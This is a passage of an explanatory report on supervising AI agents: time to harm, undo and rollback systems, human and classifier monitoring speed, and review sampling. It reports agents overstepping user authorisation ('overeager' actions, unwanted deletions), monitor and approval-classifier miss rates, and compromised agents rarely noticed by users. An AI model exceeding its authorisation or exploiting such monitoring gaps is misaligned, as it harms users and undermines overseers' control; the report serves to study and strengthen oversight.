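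There is little direct evidence on how strongly agents' mistakes cluster. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models for Forecasting* (2025) describes a model in which faults do not occur independently, but it deals with spikes of outages in machine-learning services, not mistakes by agents.

A shared cause can also disable both the agent and its protection. The 1 in 10,000 chance for the two aircraft parts holds only if they fail independently. If a monitor runs on the same language model as the agent, a misleading document could cause both to make errors. The monitor might then miss the agent's mistake despite passing every routine test.

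Reviews can also miss defects, so 11% is an optimistic figure for the checkout bug. Wang reports that almost none of the industrial case studies using delay times supported the assumption that inspectors find every defect.

Updates cause a different problem because they can change the failure rate, which is hard to measure even for a machine that stays the same. EPRI suggests observing a device for about six times its average time between failures, which for the monitor would be 2,400 days, or more than six years. Watching ten identical monitors would take 240 days, but they would have to work under the same conditions throughout. A new version of the agent's language model can make the old data useless. It can also break the monitor immediately, for example by changing the format of the actions the monitor reads. The monitor therefore needs a test after every update as well as every 8 days.

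When data are missing, Nowlan and Heap recommend starting with cautious decisions and revising them with experience. Under an older policy, the US aviation regulator let airlines lengthen the interval between engine overhauls by no more than 100 hours at a time, with at least three months between extensions. A company could similarly return to frequent reviews of its agents after each update, then lengthen the interval in steps. If a new model arrives every few months, though, the interval may never get very long.

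## How long a mistake takes to do damage

The calculations so far used a given time to harm, such as two hours for the price list or an average wait of 30 days for the foreign order. For a real agent, somebody has to estimate that time, and the estimate depends on how the damage happens.

### Five courses of harm

Some actions do their damage at once. If an agent emails one customer's invoice to another, the recipient may read it within seconds, and the disclosure can't be undone. Because the time to harm is close to zero, a watcher or reviewer would act too late, and only a check before the action helps.

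Other damage becomes permanent when an undo window closes. The shop can recall some payments until the bank settles them, and it can restore a deleted file until the backup system overwrites the last copy. In these cases, the time to harm is the time left in the window when the agent acts.

Damage can also grow with time, as when a shop charges wrong prices hour after hour. Correcting one charge is cheap and correcting a thousand is not, so time to harm runs until the accumulated damage passes what the owner can accept. If the wrong charges begin *h* hours after the mistake, *k* customers an hour pay them, and the owner can put up with *n* of them, then:

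**time to harm = *h* + *n*/*k***

The shop in the earlier example accepted no affected orders, which gave it two hours. If it could accept ten, at 20 orders an hour, it would have two and a half hours.

A latent mistake does no damage until a demand triggers it, as a foreign address triggers the checkout bug, so its time to harm is the wait for that demand. Errors can also stay latent within a single run. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace the original error in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median error arose 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before its result became visible was 67% of the run's length. In a separate case from the paper, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else,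 and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The percentages measure the delay before a failed result, which isn't always damage, but they show how much work an agent can build on an early error.

Finally, an error can spread when other systems act on it. Suppose an agent records 5 units in stock instead of 500, and overnight the purchasing software orders 495 more. Correcting the number in the morning does not cancel the order. Time to harm ends when a person or program first does something that correcting the original error won't reverse. In *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*, Kaffes writes that he has seen problems move through a network faster than a person could begin to understand them. He recommends recording what changed, when, which agent changed it and who relied on the change next, because without the last item nobody knows what else to repair.

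One mistake can take several of these courses. The wrong price list costs more every hour, and it also spreads if a price-comparison site copies it. The time to harm is how long the fastest course takes to reach unacceptable damage.

### When an undo stops working

Suppose the shop makes a backup every night at 02:00 and keeps the last 14. At 15:00 on a Monday, the agent deletes a folder of supplier contracts. That morning's backup is the last one that contains them, and the system overwrites it two weeks after making it, so the time to harm is 13 days and 11 hours. If the shop kept only three backups, the time to harm would be 2 days and 11 hours. A contract first saved at noon that Monday isn't in any backup, so its time to harm is zero.

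An undo can fail for other reasons than a missing copy. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly:

- Somebody has recorded the earlier state in full.
- Whoever undoes the action can write that state back without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The time to catch a mistake before it does damage ends as soon as one of these conditions stops being true. For example, the first customer may open the page weeks before the backup expires.

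An undo can also do more harm if colleagues have kept working since the agent acted. Waghmare and Sufi tested undoing an agent's edits to files that another person had since edited. Restoring the saved copy erased the other person's work in all eight cases. Merging the changes preserved that work when the two edits were in different paragraphs, and left the decision to a person when both were on the same line. In a database, removing a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had added since. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so a check that only compared it with the original would have missed the lost row.

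### How often agents act irreversibly

The main evidence from actual use comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of 998,481 tool calls. A tool call is a single request by the model to do something, such as run a command or send a message. About 0.8% of the calls appeared to take an irreversible action, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way.

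Anthropic sampled the calls at random from its API traffic and had its model Claude label each one, using the instructions and conversation that preceded it. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data, but they checked the labels against internal data where they could. In those checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. Some of the calls came from tests, in which a "payment" may not have moved any money.

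Even if few calls are irreversible, a large share of tasks can include one. If every call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. In practice, irreversible calls probably cluster in agents whose job is to send messages or move money, which would leave many long tasks with none.

The share also depends on whether one counts the tools agents have or the calls they make. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use and rated 115 of them, or 21%, as irreversible in their broadest use, but an agent may hardly ever call such a tool. The ratings are also drafts. One of the two authors reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, and he agreed with only 75 and judged that 67 understated how hard the tool's effects are to undo.

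Anthropic could not link the calls into sessions, so Claude judged each one separately. Judging calls separately can miss harm that builds up over several harmless steps. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that investigates an outage. The agent reads logs that happen to contain a secret key, summarises them, and posts the summary to a team's chat channel. Reading logs is necessary and telling the team is expected, but together the steps can reveal the key. In tests on 45 workflows with risks of this kind, defences modelled on existing products stopped 14 before the harmful effect, while a system that examined the whole workflow stopped all 45.

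Waghmare and Sufi found a similar gap in recordings of attacks on agents. A rule that required approval before every change covered the harmful action in 18 of 29 attacks. A second rule also took account of what the agent had already read, and treated fetching a web page as a possible way to leak it. That rule covered all 29 attacks but led to nine more approval requests over 1,209 ordinary runs.

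Anthropic's labels also leave out how long an action stays reversible. Overwriting a file is reversible while a copy exists, but a yes-or-no label doesn't record whether that copy will last an hour or a year.

### Estimating the time to harm

The estimate starts with a list of everything the agent can do, including actions its task doesn't call for. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* describes an agent that is asked to organise someone's files and deletes what it takes for duplicates, so its owner would have needed "delete" on the list. The owner could look first for the actions that Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* classes as irreversible: financial transactions, deleting or overwriting data, and sending communications. Actions through another company's software are reversible only under that company's conditions,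 so the owner has to look those up.

For each action, the owner then works backward from the damage. An invented list for the shop's agent might look like this:

| Action | First damage the shop cannot cheaply undo | Time to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Delete product photos | Backup system overwrites the last copy | 13 days |
| Issue a refund | Payment provider sends the money | 1 day |
| Edit a draft product page | A colleague publishes it the next morning | 15 hours |
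| Change the price list | First customer pays a wrong price | 2 hours |
| Email customers | First customer reads the message | Seconds |

The shop should plan for the fastest credible harm rather than the average of these times. The average is about three days, but a mistaken email does its damage in seconds. If the shop removes the agent's permission to send email, the next fastest harm comes from a mistake in the price list, which the shop has two hours to catch. Deciding which harms are credible takes some judgement. A typo in an email to a colleague does too little damage to count as harm here, and the shop can ignore damage that would need several unlikely coincidences.

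Each entry in the table assumes that the undo works, so the owner should rehearse it. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collects 128 public reports of people using recovery functions with real agents. The run recovered fully in 19 cases and partly in 54, recovery failed in 45, and the other ten were unclear. Rolling back the agent's changes worked fully in only one of 15 reports. One user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit and lost their own unsaved work with it. A user of another coding agent, Kilo Code, found that the undo reversed the main agent's edits but not those of its helpers. Most of the reports are complaints on the software site GitHub, where people write when something breaks, so these numbers don't give a failure rate. The owner can still use the reports to choose what to try in a rehearsal.

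A rehearsal of a restoration should use the same software as the real work. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three restored unsaved text from a rich-text editor. The rehearsal also shows how long the restoration takes, which counts toward the time to respond.

The owner can then use incident logs to correct the estimate. For each past mistake, the owner can note when the agent acted and when the first lasting damage followed, and replace the figure in the table if the actual time was shorter. Near misses are also useful, since they may show how much time was left before damage. An organisation with few incidents of its own can read about other people's. Hapuarachchi considers public issue trackers a usable but biased source on recovery.

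### Designing for a longer time to harm

The owner of an agent can often change the figures in the table. An email that the agent saves as a draft does nothing until someone sends it. A payment that waits until the next morning gives an evening reviewer time to cancel it. Delayed deletion, in which files first go to a folder that the system empties after 30 days, leaves time to recover them, but only if the agent lacks permission to empty that folder or delete the backups.

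A staging copy is a separate version of a website or database where the agent makes changes before anyone transfers them to the real one. This keeps other systems from acting on an error. Some services also offer a dry run, which shows what a command would do without carrying it out.

Rate limits and small first batches don't delay the first damage, but they limit how much follows. Suppose an agent starts emailing 6,000 customers a discount code that doesn't work. An employee notices after 30 minutes and needs another 10 to stop the mailing.

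| How the emails go out | Wrong emails sent | Time a correct mailing takes |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 6,000 | 1 minute |
| 10 a minute | 400 | 10 hours |
| 20 at first, the rest an hour later | 20 | 1 hour |

The small first batch is better on both counts here, but only if somebody notices the problem within the hour. If nobody does, 6,000 customers still get the wrong code, an hour later. The rate limit leaves more time, because an employee who notices after three hours can still spare most of the customers.

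Holding an action back is usually safer than planning to reverse it. Wang and colleagues write that when effects can be delayed, "staging removes the need to undo them".

### Research on undo for agents

GoEx, an early attempt at a general undo for agents, is a program that carries out a model's actions and lets the user reverse them. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the action beforehand. Judging afterwards works only if people can reverse a bad result, or if the possible harm is limited.

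GoEx offered two ways to reverse a database change. It could keep the change provisional until the user confirmed it, which guaranteed a clean reversal but slowed the database. Or it could have the language model write a command to reverse the change, test that command on a small imitation of the database, and then make the change without waiting for confirmation. This was faster but didn't guarantee that the reversal would work. For files, GoEx used the version-control program Git, which keeps earlier versions but only inside the folder it manages. GoEx could not take back a sent email after the short period that some services allow. For email deletion, the researchers proposed copying the email before deleting it. Where an action could not be undone, they limited the possible damage, for example by letting the agent read email but not send it.

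Later systems hold back the actions that GoEx could not reverse. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) built and tested a system of the same name that sorts actions by how it can reverse them. When an agent books a holiday, Atomix lets it reserve a refundable flight and a hotel with a cancellation fee right away, but holds the confirmation email until the whole booking has succeeded. If a step fails, Atomix cancels the reservations and discards the email.

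The researchers compared several methods on 500 emails that should never have gone out because the task had failed or changed:

| Method | Emails that went out anyway |
|---|---|
| No protection | 100% |
| Offsetting completed actions afterwards | 80% |
| Restoring an earlier state and trying again | 40% |
| Atomix | 0% |
| Atomix with email wrongly classed as reversible | 60% |

All the methods delivered the 500 valid emails. Two other methods that hold messages back also let no invalid emails through, but they needed more programming for each tool. The last row shows how much the results depend on someone classifying the actions correctly.

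Atomix stops an email if the task it belongs to fails. It does not check whether the email is correct, so if the agent books the wrong week without any technical error, the confirmation still goes out. Mohammadi and colleagues let developers add such a check. The delay helps with an agent's honest mistakes only if a person or program examines the action before its release.

Cordon checks the agent's complete workflow before releasing any changes or messages. Until then, it runs local changes on a shadow copy and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. In its tests, a rollback took a median of about 4 milliseconds, but it too cannot recall a message after releasing it.

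Another approach is to block any action that can't be undone. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tests a program that looks for a way to reverse each action before allowing it. The program scores a series of actions by the least reversible step, much as the shop plans for its fastest harm. On simulated customer-service tasks with six language models, it improved results in only eight of 18 combinations of model and business area. Four of the six models did better on airline tasks, but the score of one of the strongest fell from 0.38 to 0.17 on retail tasks. Because the score measures completed tasks and not prevented harm, it shows the drawbacks of blocking more clearly than the benefits.

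Undoing an agent's actions works best where one organisation controls everything the agent acts on. STRATUS, a system of agents that repairs cloud services, keeps a list of its actions and reverses a repair that makes things worse. Its developers report at least 1.5 times the success rate of earlier repair agents. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake* (2026) describes a commercial function from the software company Rubrik that rolls back an agent's changes to files, databases and settings. A Rubrik manager warned that bank transfers and actions outside the customer's own systems are harder to undo.

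For those outside effects, researchers have proposed *compensation*, a second action that offsets the first, such as a refund for a wrong charge. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) pairs each of an agent's operations with a compensating one. Hapuarachchi, a co-author of that paper, examined 38 agent programs in practical use and found none that compensates for an agent's actions in other people's systems. Three research systems had tested compensation, all on benchmarks.

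*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's working context, which a program can always roll back, from the changes the agent has made in the world. Wang and colleagues judged that a perfect rollback of the agent would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or rule again. A restored agent can also repeat an action it has already taken. If it words a payment request slightly differently the second time, the bank may treat the request as new and pay twice.

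### What the extra time costs

The most obvious drawback is delay. A supplier waits longer for a held payment, and the mailing that took a minute now takes ten hours. Chen and colleagues found that tasks ran about a quarter faster with Cordon than without it, but only when they excluded the time spent waiting for approval. If an agent works at night, that wait could last until morning.

Thirty complete backups of a 200-gigabyte database need 6 terabytes of storage, although systems that save only the changes need less. Old backups also contain information that the shop may have promised to erase, so keeping them longer to undo the agent's mistakes can delay the deletion of a customer's data.

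Some of the harm falls on other people, and a rollback doesn't undo it. While Atomix holds a hotel room for a booking that later fails, another traveller may find the hotel full and go elsewhere. Cancelling the reservation frees the room but doesn't bring that traveller back. Similarly, if a wrong charge causes someone's rent payment to bounce, a refund returns the money but doesn't undo the bounced payment.

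## How quickly live watching and pre-execution checks catch a mistake

Extra time before the damage helps only if somebody finds the mistake before it runs out. Once a sign of the mistake appears, a watcher has to notice it, understand it and decide what to do before a stop can take effect. Researchers have mostly measured these steps separately, and some of the best measurements of how long they take come from drivers of automated cars.

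### Noticing

People often look away while an agent works. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, observed 16 employees of a large technology company while agents built web tools or generated videos for them. With the ordinary interface, the median wait was 76 seconds. Participants left the agent's browser tab in 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of the waiting time on other tabs, where some answered messages, shopped for a gift or read lunch menus. A side panel that listed the agent's decisions and answered questions about its work cut the time on other tabs to 13%, but participants reported more mental effort when using it.

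People who watch for occasional signals miss more of them as time passes, with a clear decline after the first half hour, as the psychologist Norman Mackworth showed in 1948. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews later research, which found that reactions also slow down. In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment, a 30-second pause every five minutes greatly reduced both the missed signals and the slowing. An employer who wants an agent watched all morning should therefore schedule breaks, since reminders are unlikely to help.

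Watching an agent also narrows what people look at. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised an agent on web pages designed to manipulate users. They concentrated on the agent's path, lost track of the rest of the page, and had to divide their attention between its written plan and its actions. Supervision still made them less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks, because they often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected.

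Deliberate deception is much harder to notice. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people agents that an attacker had secretly compromised, and only 8.6% noticed anything wrong.

### One person watching twelve agents

Many developers run several agents at once. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes some who kept two to four sessions side by side, in windows so small that details were easy to miss. Others gave each agent a full screen and switched between them.

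Someone who watches the agents in turn is inspecting each one at frequent intervals, so the average delay can be calculated from the interval. With 12 agents and 20 seconds for each, the watcher returns to the same agent every 4 minutes. If each look counts as a single moment, a sign of a mistake that stays on the screen will have been there for an average of 2 minutes, half the interval, before the watcher even sees it.

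A person watching may miss a sign that disappears. For example, an error message that scrolls away after one minute overlaps with a 20-second look in at most (60 + 20)/240, or a third, of cases.

| Agents | Time until the next look at the same agent | Average wait for a lasting sign | Chance of seeing a one-minute sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 min | 30 s | 100% |
| 12 | 4 min | 2 min | 33% |
| 60 | 20 min | 10 min | 7% |

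The last column is optimistic because it counts even the briefest overlap as seen. All these figures also assume that the watcher never stops to investigate. If the watcher stops for 4 minutes to investigate one agent, the other 11 go unwatched, and that round takes 8 minutes instead of 4.

### Understanding

Four minutes is a realistic time for working out whether an agent has made a mistake. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company judged answers that a web-browsing agent had produced. They could read the agent's log, look at its screenshots and use a browser, and were asked to finish within about five minutes.

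Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 271 seconds on average with a standard interface and 230 seconds with a new one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Overall accuracy was 73% with the standard interface and 77% with the new one, a difference that doesn't mean much in such a small study. However, participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it with the new interface, rating their confidence 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. Participants saw only finished work, so someone who had followed the agent from the start might be faster. Someone who wasn't expecting an error might take longer.

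To see where checking fails, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted mistakes in a coding agent's work. Each of 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with the agent. In two of them, the agent's program contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The researchers had usable results for 71 of these programs and traced how far each participant got:

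| Step reached | Programs |
|---|---|
| Participant did some checking beyond the required automatic check | 65 of 71 |
| Checking addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Checking produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| Participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without completing all these steps, which brings the total to 28, or 39%. Most failures came from checking the wrong thing. For instance, one program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five cases, the participant had evidence of the defect but did not recognise what it meant.

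Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on the programs they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they didn't, though some of the extra time probably went into the repair. High confidence did not reliably indicate success. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

An obvious failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a program that had visibly failed. They fixed only 1 of 11 when they had worked on one correct program in between, though this second result is weak evidence because it comes from only six people.

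### Deciding and stopping

*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) describes a driving simulator experiment in which an automated car drifted off course without any alert. The researchers subtracted the driver's reaction time from the time the car would have taken to leave the road, which is almost the same calculation as the margin. Drivers reacted more slowly to milder failures. A mistake that takes longer to do harm may therefore take longer to detect, which uses up some of the extra time. The researchers' model predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures.

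Most takeover studies measure from the moment the car alerts the driver, so they leave out the time needed to notice a failure that triggers no alert. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reports an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds across earlier studies, whose own averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers take far longer than average, so a car that allows only the average time gives them too little. But drivers may mistake very early alerts for false alarms.

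*Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* found that drivers took 3.12 seconds on average to react and another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the car. The slowest reaction took 5.55 seconds, and the slowest recovery took 21.2 seconds. When Summer Yue ran to her computer, she had already reacted but had not yet regained control.

An alert can also come too late to be useful. In road tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars warned the driver only about half a second before they left the lane. With an average reaction time of 2.72 seconds, a driver would respond about 2.2 seconds after the car had left the lane.

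The three seconds in which drivers can respond are a poor guide to how quickly a person can stop an agent, because steering is a practised skill and the right response to a drifting car is usually obvious. Alerts about agents may also have to wait for a reviewer. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, point to security teams that receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false.

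### How people supervise Claude Code

The largest set of data on people supervising agents comes from Anthropic's February 2026 analysis of Claude Code. It measures *turns*, which run from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so someone checking 12 agents in rotation would usually miss it. The longest turns grew, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

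Experienced users approved fewer actions individually but interrupted more often:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude acted without any manual approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee Claude. New users check each action before Claude takes it, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign of "some form of active monitoring".

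That is plausible, but the data can't show whether users caught mistakes in time. This would require knowing when Claude made a mistake, when the user recognised it and when any damage followed. An interruption ten seconds after Claude deletes the wrong folder counts the same as one ten seconds before, and mistakes that nobody notices produce no interruption.

Many interruptions also have other causes. Claude classified 500,000 interruptions and found that users made 32% of them to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because they already had enough help. Fewer interruptions can also be a good sign. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

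Review times would be a better indicator of reviewers' attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or don't get longer as the agent's work becomes more complex.

### Approval before the action

A pre-execution check takes place before the action runs, so the time to harm has not yet started. If the reviewer refuses a mistaken action, it never happens. A slow reviewer delays the work without adding to the damage, so the check's effectiveness depends mainly on how many mistaken actions the reviewer approves.

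Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because the requests they accepted may have been fine. Repeated approval also doesn't prove trust, since it may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt did not explain what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

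Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how often reviewers approve actions they should refuse. In one of their scenarios, a user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, but the agent has filled the file with raw invoice data. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions, with one of four interfaces:

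| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Reviewers clearly approved fewer unsafe requests when they had more information, but they took longer. At these speeds, reviewing 100 requests would take 27 minutes with the short description and over an hour with the log. Error rates may be higher in everyday work, where far fewer than half of the requests are unsafe and reviewers have less reason to be suspicious.

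### Misses and false alarms

A program can do the approving instead. In Claude Code's auto mode, a language model acting as a classifier allows or blocks each action, except some low-risk ones that skip it. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, users had to turn it on. By November 2026 it was the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

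The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter, told to block when in doubt, gives a yes-or-no answer. If it flags an action, the model considers the same action again and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic tested the system on ordinary actions by its employees' agents, on real "overeager" actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and on artificial attempts to leak data:

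| | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked (10,000 tested) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 tested) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed (1,000 tested) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more overeager actions through. Suppose agents attempt 10,000 ordinary actions and 100 overeager ones. The quick filter alone would wrongly block 850 ordinary actions and miss about 7 overeager ones. Both stages together would wrongly block 40 and miss 17.

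Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm each error does. If a person had to examine every blocked action, 850 false alarms would soon lead to approval fatigue. In auto mode a false alarm does little harm, because the agent receives the refusal and usually finds another way. The system calls in the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. A company whose agent could do severe and permanent damage might still prefer the quick filter alone. Two stages also save computing. Srikumar and Nguyen report that a similar design reduced the extra computing needed for another Anthropic safety system from 23% to about 1%.

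In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, asking an agent to clean up a proposed code change is not consent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all permission prompts, but arguably worse for those who carefully approve every action.

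The 17% is also imprecise because it represents only about nine of 52 actions. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The sample may also be biased, because Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore contains no overeager actions that everyone overlooked. The figure for data leaks comes from a larger sample, but it covers only one kind of harm, and the attempts were artificial.

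### Why average detection times mislead

Missed mistakes have no detection time, so averages leave them out, just as dwell time figures leave out undiscovered intrusions. This makes every monitor look faster than it is and can make a better monitor look worse.

Suppose a monitor catches 80 of 100 mistakes, after 30 seconds on average. A new version catches the same 80 just as quickly, plus 15 harder ones that take 10 minutes each. The average time to detect rises from 30 seconds to 2 minutes, even though the new version is better.

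The share of all mistakes caught before the deadline is a fairer measure. If a mistake causes damage after 20 minutes and takes 5 minutes to stop, the monitor has 15 minutes to catch it. Within that time, the old version catches 80% of mistakes and the new one catches 95%. To calculate this share, you need to know how many mistakes there were, including those nobody noticed. One way is to plant known mistakes, as Dissanayake and colleagues did, and count how many the monitor or watcher finds. The result depends on which mistakes the tester chooses, since participants in that experiment fixed 75% of the defects in one task and 8% in another.

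## How quickly later review catches a mistake

With later review, a mistake can go uncorrected for hours or days before anyone looks at the work. But the reviewer can take more time and see how the work turned out.

### The parts of the delay

If reviews take place every *T* days, a mistake waits an average of *T*/2 days for the next one, as with scheduled tests of a monitor. The work may then sit in a queue, and reading it takes more time. If the reviewer misses the mistake, it remains until the next review, *T* days later.

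Suppose each round finds the mistake with probability *p*, and the mistake stays findable. On average, (1 − *p*)/*p* rounds fail before one succeeds, which gives:

**expected delay = *T*/2 + queue + reading time + *T*(1 − *p*)/*p***

Queue and reading time count only once because, in a round that misses the mistake, they fall within the wait for the next round. With daily review and *p* = 0.5, the expected delay is 1.5 days plus queue and reading time, which the table leaves out.

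| Chance of finding the mistake in each round | Daily review | Weekly review |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6 days | 4.3 days |
| 50% | 1.5 days | 10.5 days |
| 25% | 3.5 days | 24.5 days |

By this formula, a careless daily reviewer who finds 25% of mistakes is slightly faster than a careful weekly one who finds 90%. But the formula assumes that every round covers the old work again, and most work gets only one review. The colleague who checks the shop's changes at 17:00 on Tuesday checks only Wednesday's changes the next day. A mistake missed on Tuesday goes unnoticed until a customer complains or something else prompts another look, as happened with an incident at Anthropic that a first review missed. When each change is reviewed only once, the careless daily reviewer misses 75% of mistakes and the careful weekly one misses 10%.

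Repeating the review may not help either, because a reviewer tends to miss the same things each time. *The Specification as Quality Gate*, a small 2026 study, planted one bug in each of several short programs. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a wrong leap-year rule, in every run. Other bugs broke an industry rule that the code did not mention. For example, one program scheduled aircraft maintenance only when both flight hours and flight cycles passed their limits, although either should have been enough. Detection rates for these bugs ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and how obscure the rule was. If a reviewer always finds the same half of the mistakes, *p* looks like 0.5 after one round, but ten more rounds find nothing new. Giving the reviewer the missing rule would help more.

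### Queues and reading time

Most measurements of later review come from *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program that normally wait for approval before joining the main code. A slow review queue then delays the release rather than the discovery of damage. If a team accepts changes first and reviews them afterwards, the wait in the queue adds to the time to detect.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) measured the wait for a first human review of pull requests that five coding agents opened in 2024 and 2025. The median wait was between one and four hours for four of the agents and 12.6 hours for Claude Code, probably because Claude Code's changes were much larger. Its median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with fewer than 100 for the others. The median waits exclude pull requests that no person reviewed.

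A queue also grows when work arrives faster than people read it. If an agent produces 30 changes a day and a reviewer gets through 25, the backlog reaches 100 changes after 20 working days, and a new change waits four days. Faster agents make this more likely. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites data from more than 10,000 developers showing that review time per pull request rose 91% in teams that used AI heavily.

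Even for a simple task, an agent log can take a while to read. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that had to work out which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a reviewer would need about half an hour to read the log without checking anything in it.

### Reviewing a sample

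A reviewer who can't read everything can read a random sample. With a 10% sample, a mistake in only one output has a 10% chance of reaching the reviewer. If the mistake occurs in *k* outputs, the chance that at least one of them is in the sample is 1 − 0.9<sup>*k*</sup>.

| Outputs containing the mistake | Reviewer always recognises it | Reviewer recognises it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
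| 10 | 65% | 40% |
| 50 | 99% | 92% |

Checking a sample of an agent's work is best suited to mistakes that repeat and do little harm each time. If an agent answers customers' emails for a shop and gives the wrong returns deadline in five emails a day, a colleague who reads one email in ten will find the error after two days on average, when about ten wrong emails have gone out. If the agent instead mistakenly promises one customer a €5,000 refund, the colleague will probably never see that email.

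The sample can include more of the changes that are likely to need fixing. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed agents' pull requests after projects had accepted them. Within the same project, a request with ten times as many *commits* (separately saved steps) had about six times the odds of needing a fix within 30 days. A reviewer could read every request with many commits and sample the rest.

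The university tutors in Faas and colleagues' study did this kind of partial review for three months. Their AI assistant had 2,493 interactions with 159 statistics students, and each tutor had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. At that minimum, eight tutors would cover about 480 conversations in twelve weeks, or roughly a fifth.

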